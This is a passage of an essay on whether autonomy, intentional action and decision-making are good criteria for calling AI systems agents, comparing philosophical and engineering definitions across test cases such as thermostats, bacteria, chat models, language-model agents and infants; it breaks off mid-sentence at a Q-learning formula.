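# Autonomy, intentional action and decision-making as criteria for agency in artificial systems

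## What it means to call something an agent

An agent is something that can act, rather than something that things merely happen to, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Philosophers have discussed agency since Aristotle, mostly with human beings in mind. Artificial intelligence researchers also call programs and robots agents, and AI companies now sell products under that name. People usually justify calling a particular system an agent by saying that it works on its own, makes decisions, or acts intentionally. Whether any of these is a good test depends on what people mean by "agent", and philosophers and engineers have meant different things by it.

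The word "agent" rests on a contrast between what something does and what happens to it. If a gust of wind knocks a woman to the ground, the fall happens to her, but getting up is something she does. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, points out that this distinction matters for how we respond to things. It would be a mistake to dodge a chasing dog as if it were a flying ball. A human pursuer differs from both because we can ask him to justify himself and hold him to account if he can't.

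Turning the contrast into a definition is harder. Defining agency as "the capacity to act" is circular, and "the capacity to make things happen" is too broad, since the sun causes sunburn and vinegar curdles milk. Ferrero doesn't define agency and uses the word as a placeholder for whatever turns out to explain the contrast. He does distinguish two senses of "agent", a kind of being and a role. A man whose arm jerks in a spasm is still an agent by kind, but he is not the agent of that movement. Attributing agency is a separate matter, because an observer can treat or describe something as an agent whether or not it is one. Someone who swears at a printer, for example, hasn't shown that the printer is an agent.

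### Two uses of the word

Analytic philosophers usually use "agency" in a narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines the standard conception this way: a being has agency if and only if it can act intentionally. This conception comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who in the 1950s and 1960s tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason. On the most common theory, the reason is a belief and a desire that together cause the action. Something done unintentionally still counts as an action if it results from doing something else intentionally. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because she turned on the light intentionally.

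On a weak reading, which Ferrero notes, "intentional" means little more than goal-directed, and many animals qualify. On a stronger reading, an agent must understand its goals as goals, make plans and be willing to give reasons, which describes adult humans and perhaps nobody else.

The AI sense is far wider. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For a robot these might be cameras and motors. For a program, keystrokes and network packets do the one job, and writing a file or displaying something on a screen does the other. The behaviour of the agent is then a function

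f : P* → A

from the set P* of possible percept sequences (everything the agent has perceived so far) to the set A of actions. Their toy example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the square it is on is dirty, it sucks; if not, it moves to the other square. One could write the whole function out as a table with a row for every percept sequence, though for most agents the table would be absurdly long.

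This definition does not depend on how a system works internally. Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function from the agent program that implements it. The same function could come from a stored lookup table or from a system that models its surroundings and plans ahead, and both would be agents. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's lecture slides adapted from Russell and Norvig's book, lists a thermostat as an agent beside humans and robots. A pocket calculator can also be treated as an agent that "chooses" to display 4 after someone types 2 + 2, though Russell and Norvig, who give this example, remark that the analysis would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

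One system can therefore be an agent in the first sense and not in the second, or the reverse. A chat model answering a question is an agent in the textbook sense, because a trained network maps its percept, the prompt, to an action, the reply. It is an agent in the philosophers' sense only if it replies for reasons, which depends on what produces the reply. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium held by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO in May 2026, records the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi's denial that such models act for reasons. In her view, large language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and behaving like an agent does not give them any. She and a textbook author could agree on every fact about the model and still give different answers about whether it is an agent.

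Engineers often use "agent" more narrowly than the textbook does. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people do not typically count earlier AI systems, such as those that recognise handwritten digits, as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. Yet a digit recogniser takes in an image and outputs a label, which is all the textbook definition requires. Today "AI agent" usually means a language model connected to tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out multi-step tasks.

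The differences between these uses matter mainly because people don't keep them apart. Facal describes how public discussion, and sometimes scientific discussion, moves between them, so that a system called an "agent" because it has inputs and outputs comes to be described as having "choices" and "intentions". Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, partly blames the textbook, which he says starts from an undefended premise that artificial systems are agents. That is a little harsh, since the textbook presents the notion of an agent as a tool, but he has a point about the wider field. He notes that AI researchers are much more careful about claiming that their systems understand anything than about claiming that they act, and it is not obvious why the second claim should need less justification.

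### Whether a system can act, and whether it just did

The philosopher Wong separates two questions that his colleagues had rarely distinguished. The problem of agenthood is whether a system can act at all. The problem of action is whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an exercise of its agency or merely something that happens to it. Raising a hand in greeting is an action, but a hand rising because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain is not. The same distinction applies to thinking, since a person may reason her way to a solution or have it occur to her while her mind wanders.

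Asking which of a system's behaviours are actions presupposes that the system can act. If it cannot, none of its behaviour is action, however lively it looks. This is easy to miss with machines, because they usually contain some contrast that resembles the one between acting and being acted on. Wong's example is the contrast between an output that a system produces through learning and one that comes from a glitch in the circuit. The difference is real, but it does not show that the learned output is active in any substantial sense, since there is a similar difference between a washing machine running its programme and breaking down.

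Wong concedes that the dependence is partly mutual, since nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without some idea of which of its core behaviours would be its actions. Agenthood and action therefore have to be considered together, with agenthood taking priority wherever there is real doubt about the system.

For most of the history of the philosophy of action, philosophers began with healthy adults, and hardly anyone questions whether a healthy adult can act. They therefore took agenthood for granted and put all their effort into distinguishing an adult's actions from her reflexes and accidents. Even critics of the mainstream argued about adult human behaviour, such as absent-minded fidgeting or jumping for joy. A once prevalent view held that action requires reason and reason requires language, which excluded animals and infants.

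Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that taking human intentional action as the model makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. For example, a theory built for adults gives little help in deciding whether a child becomes an agent at some age, or is one from the beginning and only develops more complex control over its actions. Artificial systems raise the same problem, but with less evidence to draw on, because one cannot appeal to common ancestry or to what the system will grow up to be.

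### Architecture and behaviour

Wong sorts existing work on how to tell whether an unfamiliar system can act into two approaches. In the architectural approach, investigators study the inner workings of systems that are indisputably agents and extrapolate to other systems. Theories that otherwise have little in common share this method. Many philosophers consider a faculty of reason decisive. Physiologists look for central control rather than peripheral reflexes, and the philosopher Tyler Burge extends that idea to certain single-celled organisms that coordinate their behaviour as a whole. A third group of theories bases agency on life itself, on the ground that an organism's goals are its own because they help to keep it alive.

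This approach has a fault that Wong calls chauvinism. The criterion tends to include peculiarities of whichever systems the investigator starts from. Anyone who wants to exclude an unfamiliar architecture needs to argue that it cannot sustain agency, and the fact that no known agent has that architecture does not show this.

On the behavioural approach, an investigator studies a system as a field biologist would study a new species she cannot dissect. She watches what it does, perhaps interacts with it, and asks whether she can make sense of its behaviour without treating it as an agent. One version is Alan Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Turing proposed it as a test for thinking, and Wong extends it to agency because thinking is a form of acting. Another version is Daniel Dennett's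 intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. For example, an observer who knows nothing about a mouse's anatomy can still explain why it runs from a cat by saying that it has seen the cat and is afraid.

Judging agency by behaviour alone leads to over-attribution, since people readily see agency even in geometric figures moving on a screen. Dennett tightens the conditions by requiring that the ascription capture patterns in behaviour that other descriptions would miss. Wong thinks a deeper problem remains. He says that if a system met every behavioural condition and investigators then found nothing inside it that could plausibly ground its agency, they would surely withdraw the attribution.

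The dispute is over that "surely". A follower of Dennett can reply that if the predictions keep succeeding, no further fact could make the attribution wrong. Wong's intuition is strongest for cases like a puppet or an enormous lookup table, where we discover that the intelligence was somewhere else, and weaker when we discover only that the machinery is strange.

Wong concludes that both approaches are needed and applies them to ChatGPT. He cites a 2024 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and took actual humans for humans 67% of the time. Researchers remained unconvinced, which Wong attributes partly to poor results on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, and partly to ignorance of how the model's architecture produces its abilities. Later models have done far better on the first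 version of ARC, so the puzzle scores are no longer a good reason for doubt. Hattiangadi's 2026 objection does not depend on test scores, and for sceptics like her the question has to be settled by what happens inside the model.

### What a sound criterion has to do

Both approaches, as Wong presents them, examine one system at a time, but not everyone accepts that the individual system is the right unit of analysis. *Point and Network Notions of Artificial Intelligence Agency* (Rabiza, 2022) provides the terms for this disagreement. On a point account, agency is a property of an individual system, and the system's internal organisation explains it. Someone who asks whether a chess engine really makes decisions is usually assuming a point account.

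On a network account, agency belongs to relations among people, machines and institutions. When a driverless taxi carries a passenger across town, the agent is the whole arrangement of passenger, operating company, engineers and software.

On either account, a criterion of agency should meet four requirements. First, it should include clear agents, such as a healthy adult crossing the street, and exclude clear non-agents, such as a grain of sand in a current. The sand should be excluded even if it follows the same path as a sponge larva swimming towards a place to settle, a comparison from Chai and Railton. "Makes things happen" fails this requirement because it would count the sun as an agent for causing sunburn. "Can say why it did it" has difficulty with an infant reaching for a toy, which many people would call purposeful behaviour, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.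 The requirement is less helpful for intermediate cases, where people disagree about which cases are clear, and accepting only adult humans as clear cases reintroduces chauvinism.

It should also be possible to check whether a system meets the criterion without already assuming that it is an agent. Researchers have built "agency benchmarks" in which language models plan trips or play games, so called because a human who did these things would be acting. Wong doubts that such tests give an independent way to tell whether the model is an agent. A good score shows that the model can complete tasks that people normally describe as actions, but it leaves open whether the model acted in completing them.

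Criteria for agency should also be applied consistently, so that relevantly similar systems get the same verdict. Anyone who denies that a machine is an agent because its goals came from outside has to explain why a person whose goals came from genes and upbringing still counts as one. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, pressed this point at the IVADO symposium, and it supports the charge that the usual criteria favour humans. Few people dispute the principle of consistency, but they disagree about whether a difference such as having a metabolism is relevant.

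Finally, a criterion should suit the purpose of attributing agency. That purpose may be to predict what a system will do, to decide who is responsible for what it did, or to decide whether it has moral standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. A chess player who thinks "it wants my queen" may predict the engine very well without needing an opinion on whether anyone could blame it. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the same symposium, recommended starting from the normative question at stake and working back to the concept. Chai and Railton also observe that definitions of agency vary with their purposes, and prefer not to look for a canonical one.

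If that is right, a criterion might be sound for prediction but useless for assigning blame, and "is it an agent?" might have no single answer. How far this goes depends on whether agency is a natural kind, a category that exists independently of anyone's interests, as chemical elements do. Wong leaves this open, though he takes the psychology and neuroscience of action as a sign that a scientific account of agency is possible. If agency is a natural kind, our purpose only determines which facts about it are worth attending to, but if it isn't, our purpose partly determines what counts as an agent.

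### Seven test cases

The requirements can be applied to the seven cases below, which range from a device that hardly anyone regards as an agent, except in textbooks, to a person, whom everyone regards as one.

- A thermostat switches a heater on when the temperature falls below a set point and off when it rises above it.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so that on average it drifts towards the food.
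- A chess engine searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects.
- A chat model answering one prompt predicts a likely next fragment of text, adds it to what is already there, and repeats this until the reply is complete.
- A language-model agent working for hours runs the same kind of model in a loop, in which the model's output can start a web search or execute code, and the result goes back into its input for the next step.
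- An infant a few months old reaches for a toy and corrects the movement of its arm on the way, but has no language in which to give a reason.
- An adult acting from habit drives her usual route to work and makes each turn when the familiar junction appears, without deliberating about it.

All seven are agents by the textbook definition, which is a reason to doubt that the definition is a useful criterion for much beyond engineering. The standard conception sorts them very differently. On its strong reading, only the adult is clearly an agent, and her case still raises the problem of action, which is whether she made this particular left turn for a reason while she was thinking about lunch. For the infant and everything above it on the list, the problem of agenthood is still open.

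Some of the cases can also be compared in pairs. The thermostat and the bacterium both respond to feedback from their surroundings, but only the bacterium is alive. The chat model and the language-model agent may contain the same trained network, in which case they differ only in the loop and tools that engineers have put around it. Anyone who calls one member of such a pair an agent and not the other must explain why that difference is relevant to the capacity to act.

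## Autonomy

A robot lawnmower has operational autonomy, which means it works without outside intervention during a task. A student who drops the medical degree her parents chose for her gains goal autonomy, because she now pursues her own goals. A living cell has constitutive autonomy, because it produces and maintains itself. It stops existing if it does this badly, so outcomes matter to it in a way that they don't matter to a lawnmower.

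People call all of these simply "autonomy", although something can easily have one kind and little of another. A newborn baby has constitutive autonomy but hardly any operational autonomy, and a paralysed person who needs help with every movement may have more goal autonomy than her carers. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, complains that writers on engineering and AI often make autonomy a condition for agency without defining it consistently. A sentence like "AI agents are now autonomous" can start out meaning that nobody is supervising the software and end up suggesting that the software wants something.

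### Working without intervention

Operational autonomy is fairly easy to check, because an observer can count how often a person steps in without first deciding whether the system is an agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the roboticist George Bekey's definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) compares a self-driving car, which finds its way along different routes by itself, with a remote-controlled car, which moves only while someone is steering it.

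Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for software built on language models. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) distinguish five levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, based on how far the model determines which steps a program takes.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
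| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, for example with which inputs | Which functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

A chat model answering one prompt is a simple processor on this scale. A language-model agent working for hours is at least a multi-step agent, since the model's output determines what happens next and when to stop. The top level, full autonomy, is less clear. Mitchell and colleagues describe it in their table as creating and executing new code, but elsewhere they add that the system does so beyond predefined constraints. Coding assistants already write and run new code, usually inside a restricted environment that people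 have set up and can shut down. They are therefore fully autonomous by the table's description, but most of them are not if the system must also act beyond predefined constraints.

The scale measures how much control people have handed over, so a model whose code always crashes is as autonomous as one whose code works if both have been given the same control.

The best-known number in discussions of AI autonomy is the 50% time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete rather than its autonomy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks unaided. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023,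 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more.

The 16 hours are the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working alone. The model may finish much sooner, or fail. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the latest figure mostly shows that the model exceeds the range the test can measure. METR had already corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and it described the figures it published in June as not robust.

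Even a perfect version of METR's measure would measure competence rather than independence, because METR gives every model the same independence and varies the length of the task. A beginner working alone on a week-long programming task is as independent as an expert doing the same.

A system's competence affects how much independence people would want to give it. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) point out that small errors accumulate when no human is watching. They imagine a cake recipe followed with 98% accuracy that still produces a mixture full of eggshells and salt, which ends up in the fridge. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.98 and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting n steps right is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th step. At 0.99 per step, it falls below one half at the 69th. Halving the error rate roughly doubles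 the number of steps the system can complete with about even odds, but it doesn't change who controls the system.

Neither kind of number shows that a system is an agent. Chan and colleagues observe that many factory robots are highly autonomous but work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making. They conclude that these robots have autonomy without agency. By their definition, agency comes in degrees, and a system has more of it if, among other things, its operators don't specify how it should reach a goal. But the point doesn't depend on that definition. A thermostat may run for twenty years without anyone touching it, far longer than any language-model agent, yet it has a weaker claim to be an agent.

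Agents don't need much operational autonomy either. A driver who follows her satnav turn by turn is still driving. An infant needs help with nearly everything, but it moves its own arm when it reaches for a toy. Complete control from outside does seem to rule out agency. As Popa notes, one wouldn't attribute agency to a robot under remote control, even if it performs some sequences of operations by itself. All seven test cases meet this very low standard, even the chat model, since nobody intervenes between the prompt and the end of the reply.

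Russell and Norvig's textbook uses "autonomy" to mean independence from the designer. In a passage that Chan and colleagues quote, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives and learns. By this standard, a chess engine that learned to score positions by playing against itself is more autonomous than one whose programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, even if the two play equally well. A bacterium has fairly little autonomy in this sense because it inherits its way of finding food. However, learning how to reach a goal is different from having a goal of one's own, and the self-taught engine plays chess only because somebody wanted a chess engine.

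### Goals of one's own

Popa argues that AI systems don't have goals of their own. The more advanced kinds of machine autonomy involve pursuing goals, but designers set these goals as part of a research programme that serves human interests. A system may also set goals for itself, though these are subgoals that help it achieve what the designers wanted.

Popa's example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the app may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user accordingly. In Popa's view, explaining this requires knowing that the designers wanted people to seek help, as well as how the software works.

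Popa concludes that a system that behaves as if it were following a goal may have agency in a minimal sense, but that the goal and the responsibility belong to the people behind it. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI has even basic agency, partly because it optimises objectives that people specified in advance. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression and absorbed their oppressors' values, and add that the systems can't critically revise what they absorbed.

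One objection, which follows Jeff Sebo's point about consistency, is that people also got their first goals from outside. Popa answers that nature and nurture explain an organism's goals, whereas designers set a machine's goals for purposes of their own. Parents sometimes have purposes for their children too, so the contrast isn't perfectly clean, but the fact that somebody else planned the machine's goals might still matter.

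For decades, philosophers who write about free will have used thought experiments in which one person manipulates another. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a goddess called Diana who assembles a zygote in a deterministic world. She creates it because she knows it will develop into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up, deliberates as other people do, and does it.

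Mele's case is about whether Ernie is free and responsible. We can adapt it to test agency by adding a second man who is an atom-for-atom duplicate of Ernie, but whose zygote came about in the usual way. It would be very strange to say that one of them acts while things merely happen to the other. Diana's plan may affect whether Ernie deserves blame, but not how he produces his behaviour.

Manipulation does threaten agency when it involves continuous control, which is a matter of operational autonomy. In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes neuroscientists who produce every mental state of a man called Plum, moment by moment, so that he reasons selfishly and commits a murder. Some critics objected that this Plum isn't acting at all. Pereboom later changed the case so that the neuroscientists only press a button before Plum starts to reason, which makes him more selfish,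 and he does the rest himself. In another of Pereboom's cases, they program Plum's character at the beginning of his life and then leave him alone. The debate about that case is over whether Plum is responsible, and hardly anyone suggests that he isn't the one who commits the murder.

Another of Mele's cases, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), seems to give Formosa and colleagues more support. Beth is an easy-going philosopher whose dean has brainwashers give her the values of Ann, her industrious colleague. Mele holds that Beth isn't autonomous when she then works long hours, although Ann is. But the brainwashers bypassed values that Beth already had, whereas a newly trained model had none before its training, so it is more like Ernie or an infant. Even Beth is still acting when she writes a paper, whatever we think about the values that led her to write it.

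If these judgements are right, the fact that designers set an AI system's goals is a reason not to call it autonomous in a demanding sense, and perhaps not to blame it. It's a poor reason to deny that the system is an agent. But the judgements are about human beings, whose ability to act isn't in question. Someone who thinks machines can't act at all could accept these judgements and would still need a different argument for that view.

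Some of a system's goals arise only after it has started work. Suppose a user asks a language-model agent to speed up a website, and the agent sets out to find which pages load slowly. Popa would call this a subgoal of the user's goal. But a plumber's subgoals also serve the customer's goal of stopping a leak, and we don't conclude that those subgoals belong to the customer. The plumber has taken on the job, perhaps for the money, and could have turned it down. The agent's subgoals can't settle whether it has taken on the user's goal in a similar way, since a route planner also generates intermediate destinations. Subgoals are evidence of planning, and a system can plan toward a goal that isn't its own.

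Goals acquired in training are harder for Popa to deal with. Designers choose the data and a measure of success rather than specifying these goals directly, and training produces whatever tendencies score well, which may not be the ones the designers intended. Chan and colleagues mention algorithms meant to predict something about users that can end up shifting the users' interests instead of improving their predictions.

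Popa treats unwanted behaviour of this kind as a failure of design. One example is a toy robot that learns to run around the apartment and injures the child it should be entertaining. In Popa's view, the makers should have tested for this. That is sensible as a claim about responsibility, but colliding with children was never the makers' goal. If every tendency a machine picks up in training counts as its designers' goal, then "goal" only means something the designers caused, and whatever a child ends up wanting would likewise be its parents' goal.

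To know whether a trained system is pursuing anything, one has to look at how it selects what to do. The fact that nobody intended a goal doesn't show that it belongs to the machine. A car that pulls to the left has a tendency nobody intended, but it isn't trying to go left.

Which of the test cases count as autonomous depends on how strictly one reads "one's own". For full autonomy, Formosa and colleagues require that an agent can set and reorder its goals, has a range of worthwhile options, and can reflect critically on its values. Only the adult qualifies, even while driving to work out of habit, because she could reconsider the job. The infant, the bacterium and the machines don't qualify. So goal autonomy in this strong sense can't be necessary for agency in general, and Formosa and colleagues don't say that it is, since they credit bacteria with basic agency.

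A weaker reading is that a goal is one's own if nobody else designed it. On this reading, the bacterium and the infant have goals of their own, and the machines do not, except perhaps where training has produced a goal by accident. But this also rules out Ernie, who is as much an agent as his double. A better criterion would appeal to some fact about the system as it is now, regardless of who made it. Constitutive autonomy is the most developed proposal for what that fact might be.

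### Producing oneself

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from what they expect to be an uncontroversial description of an agent, as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derive three conditions from this, each more demanding than the description suggests.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can draw a boundary around anything, such as the pen, lamp and table that make up a workplace. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another, and so on without end. A cell avoids this regress because it keeps producing its own components and the membrane around them. On this account, robots usually count as units only because their parts hold together and an observer or designer finds it useful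 to treat them as a whole.

The condition of interactional asymmetry is that the system must be an active source of what goes on between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues consider defining this by who supplies the energy. But a gliding bird lets the wind carry it, and gliding is still something the bird does. They also consider statistical measures of influence. Here the trouble is that someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff move in much the same way for nearly all of the descent, and only the diver is acting. They settle on modulation, the ability to change the conditions of one's own interaction with the environment, and write it like this:

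dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Each changes depending on both, under a set of conditions Q. The first two equations are symmetrical, but the third breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes p, which is part of Q, during some interval T. When a diver pushes off, for example, her muscles change her relation to the ground, and gravity then moves her. The environment doesn't typically modulate the interaction in this way.

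The normativity condition requires that a system's behaviour can succeed or fail by a norm the system itself generates. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors meet the other two conditions, since the patient is an individual and the movements come from her, but they aren't actions because they can't succeed or fail by any norm of hers. In a cell, the norm comes from the cell's fragility. Its reactions have to continue in a certain way or the whole network runs down, so there is something the cell ought to do for its own sake, whatever an observer may want from it.

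Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, so that each would tend to run down in isolation. The network adjusts its coupling with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. A bacterium swimming towards sugar fits this definition well because it makes itself, changes how it swims, and depends on the food it reaches.

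Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular coupling, so their definition covers both whether a system can act and whether it just did. A kitten whose mother pulls it closer to keep it warm is an individual, and the warmth satisfies one of its norms, but the mother is the source of the movement, so the kitten isn't the agent of that interaction. It could well be the agent a minute later, when it crawls towards her by itself.

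On this account, being alive is enough for agency, at least for organisms that have to regulate their interaction with the environment. It isn't necessary, because the processes could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through what she does. On that description, the habit of the adult driving to work is part of the organisation that makes her an agent, and each drive helps to keep it going, so the habit doesn't count against her agency.

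Of the test cases, the bacterium, the infant and the adult meet all three conditions, while the thermostat and the chess engine do not. A chess engine that loses every game ends up in the same state as one that wins.

### Whether machines can meet the conditions

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that AI systems already satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, though he acknowledges their scepticism about machines. He considers an AI system an individual because observers can pick out its hardware or software, and because a system programmed to interact with its environment must be able to distinguish itself from that environment. He argues that it meets the asymmetry condition because it uses computational resources and is often the statistically significant cause of changes around it. In his view, it meets the normativity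 condition "trivially" because its programmers gave it a goal, such as minimising error or maximising reward.

Longin's arguments about individuality and asymmetry are weak as they stand. A thermostat interacts with a room but has no way to tell itself apart from it. Barandiaran and colleagues considered two readings of asymmetry, energy and statistical influence, and found both inadequate. But Longin could repair his argument about asymmetry. A language-model agent that edits the files it will read in its next step changes the conditions of its own interaction, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues mean by modulation.

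The normativity condition can't be repaired in this way, and the dispute depends on it. The premise at issue is that an agent's norms must arise from its own organisation and can't be installed by someone else. If we accept this premise, a programmed reward doesn't satisfy the condition, however well the system pursues it. Without the premise, Longin is right that the condition is trivial, but a thermostat's set point would then seem to satisfy it too. Longin himself thinks a condition that every AI system meets is too generous, and so looks for an intermediate notion of agency. Popa also uses the 2009 paper, but relies on its opening description, on which acting according to a goal is enough. Popa can therefore grant AI systems minimal agency while insisting that the goals are ours.

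The reason to accept the premise is that, without it, success and failure seem to exist only for an observer. When a chess engine loses, for example, it fails at something we wanted it to do. The regress argument supports the premise less than it may appear to. It shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, because otherwise there would be no observers to draw any. But the regress stops with human beings, and the argument doesn't rule out that a robot whose boundary was drawn by humans is also an agent.

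Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, says that there is no decisive test for telling intrinsic goals from imposed ones. The bacterium that philosophers use as an example consists of a sensor, a means of swimming, and a probabilistic link between them, and an engineer could have designed the same mechanism. We say that the mechanism serves the bacterium because we know how swimming helps the cell survive. Cummins also thinks that whether something appears to be acting depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If the system is the whole family of cats instead of the kitten, the source of the movement lies inside it, and the family appears to be acting.

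Barandiaran and colleagues have at least a partial answer to this. Their test applies to the whole cell, where swimming helps to sustain the chemistry that makes swimming possible. One could check this by experiment. The cat family probably fails the same test, since the mother would survive without her kittens, and Cummins concedes in a footnote that the family may be a poor candidate. But his argument still counts against inferring a system's own goals from its behaviour.

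The test also doesn't depend on who made the system. Suppose scientists build a living cell from scratch, and it feeds and reproduces. For Popa, the goals of the scientists' research programme would explain the cell's existence and behaviour, and the cell's goals would still be the scientists' goals. Barandiaran and colleagues would look only at how the cell maintains itself, and would regard it as an agent with its own norms, like any other cell. Their test avoids the mistake about Ernie, and their objection to present machines doesn't depend on people having designed them.

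Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and only partly meet the asymmetry condition. People build the model and keep it running, and it is unclear what the individual would be. It might be the trained network, the text passing through it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The norms come from a loss function, the measure of error that engineers use to adjust the model during training, and a bad answer doesn't endanger the model.

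Barandiaran and Almendros see more progress on asymmetry. In their view, a model answering one prompt only reacts, like something rolling down a fixed path. Engineers turn such models into agents by adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to work with. The model's output then affects its later input, so the model partly reshapes the path. A language-model agent working for hours is therefore more of a source of its own activity than a chat model, but it still doesn't qualify. Barandiaran and Almendros call it automatic rather than autonomous because it can carry out long sequences of operations unsupervised but can't define its own identity or norms.

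One of the paper's weaker claims is that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them. The paper also reports that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these models do correct themselves partway through. The argument about danger still holds, because a model that misses its own mistake is no worse off for it.

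A language-model agent would come closer if it had to earn the money for its own computing time and stopped running when the money ran out. Its work would then sustain the process that does the work, and bad decisions would have consequences for the agent itself. After it stopped, its trained network would remain intact on a disk, and someone could restart it a year later, whereas nobody can revive a starved bacterium. This difference doesn't obviously disqualify the agent, because the 2009 definition requires processes that run down in isolation but doesn't require the loss to be permanent, and some bacteria survive for years as dormant spores.

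Human action also poses a problem for the condition that agents must maintain themselves. A hunger striker is plainly acting, but what she does damages the processes that keep her alive. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that people maintain more than their metabolism. They say that our plans ultimately rest on preserving an identity, and on this view she is preserving hers as someone who doesn't give in. But almost anything a person does preserves some identity, so the condition no longer rules out much, and it becomes harder to exclude machines. A language-model agent that keeps notes on a long project, and works to keep them consistent, has a rudimentary version of such an identity. Anyone who denies that it is an agent would have to explain why losing those notes couldn't matter to it.

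## Decision-making

A vending machine selects a can when a customer presses a button, but few people would say that it decided which can to drop. The customer, who hesitated between cola and water, did decide. If making decisions is what makes something an agent, something must distinguish her selection from the machine's. Working without supervision can't be the difference, since a vending machine may do that for months. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several criteria, and the more demanding ones exclude machines and also much of what people do.

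### Learning what pays off

The least demanding view is that a system decides whenever it produces one of several possible outputs. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues start from a similar view in an article on agency and causality. They represent a choice as a variable with more than one possible value, such as whether Mr Jones turns on his lawn sprinkler, and they don't require the choice to be uncaused. A thermostat also chooses by this measure, though it has far fewer options than a person. MacDermott and colleagues don't think this is enough, because Mr Jones turns on the sprinkler to make the grass green and would probably stop if the grass no longer needed water.

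Consequences can shape behaviour through learning. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour counts as action only if learning has connected it to an internal state that tracks something in the environment. For example, a bird pecks at red pellets, finds them tasty, and comes to peck whenever its visual system registers red. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's conditions, even though it isn't pursuing anything when it labels a photograph. Training gave AlexNet internal patterns that track pandas, and it learned to output "panda" when those patterns occur.

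Butlin explains that AlexNet's outputs do not affect its later inputs. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the training program supplies the correct label for each image, and the label the network gives does not affect which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its output affects the situation it faces next. It can therefore learn to take an action that brings no immediate reward because it leads to a reward later.

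A common method, Q-learning, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, the program moves the estimate some way in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

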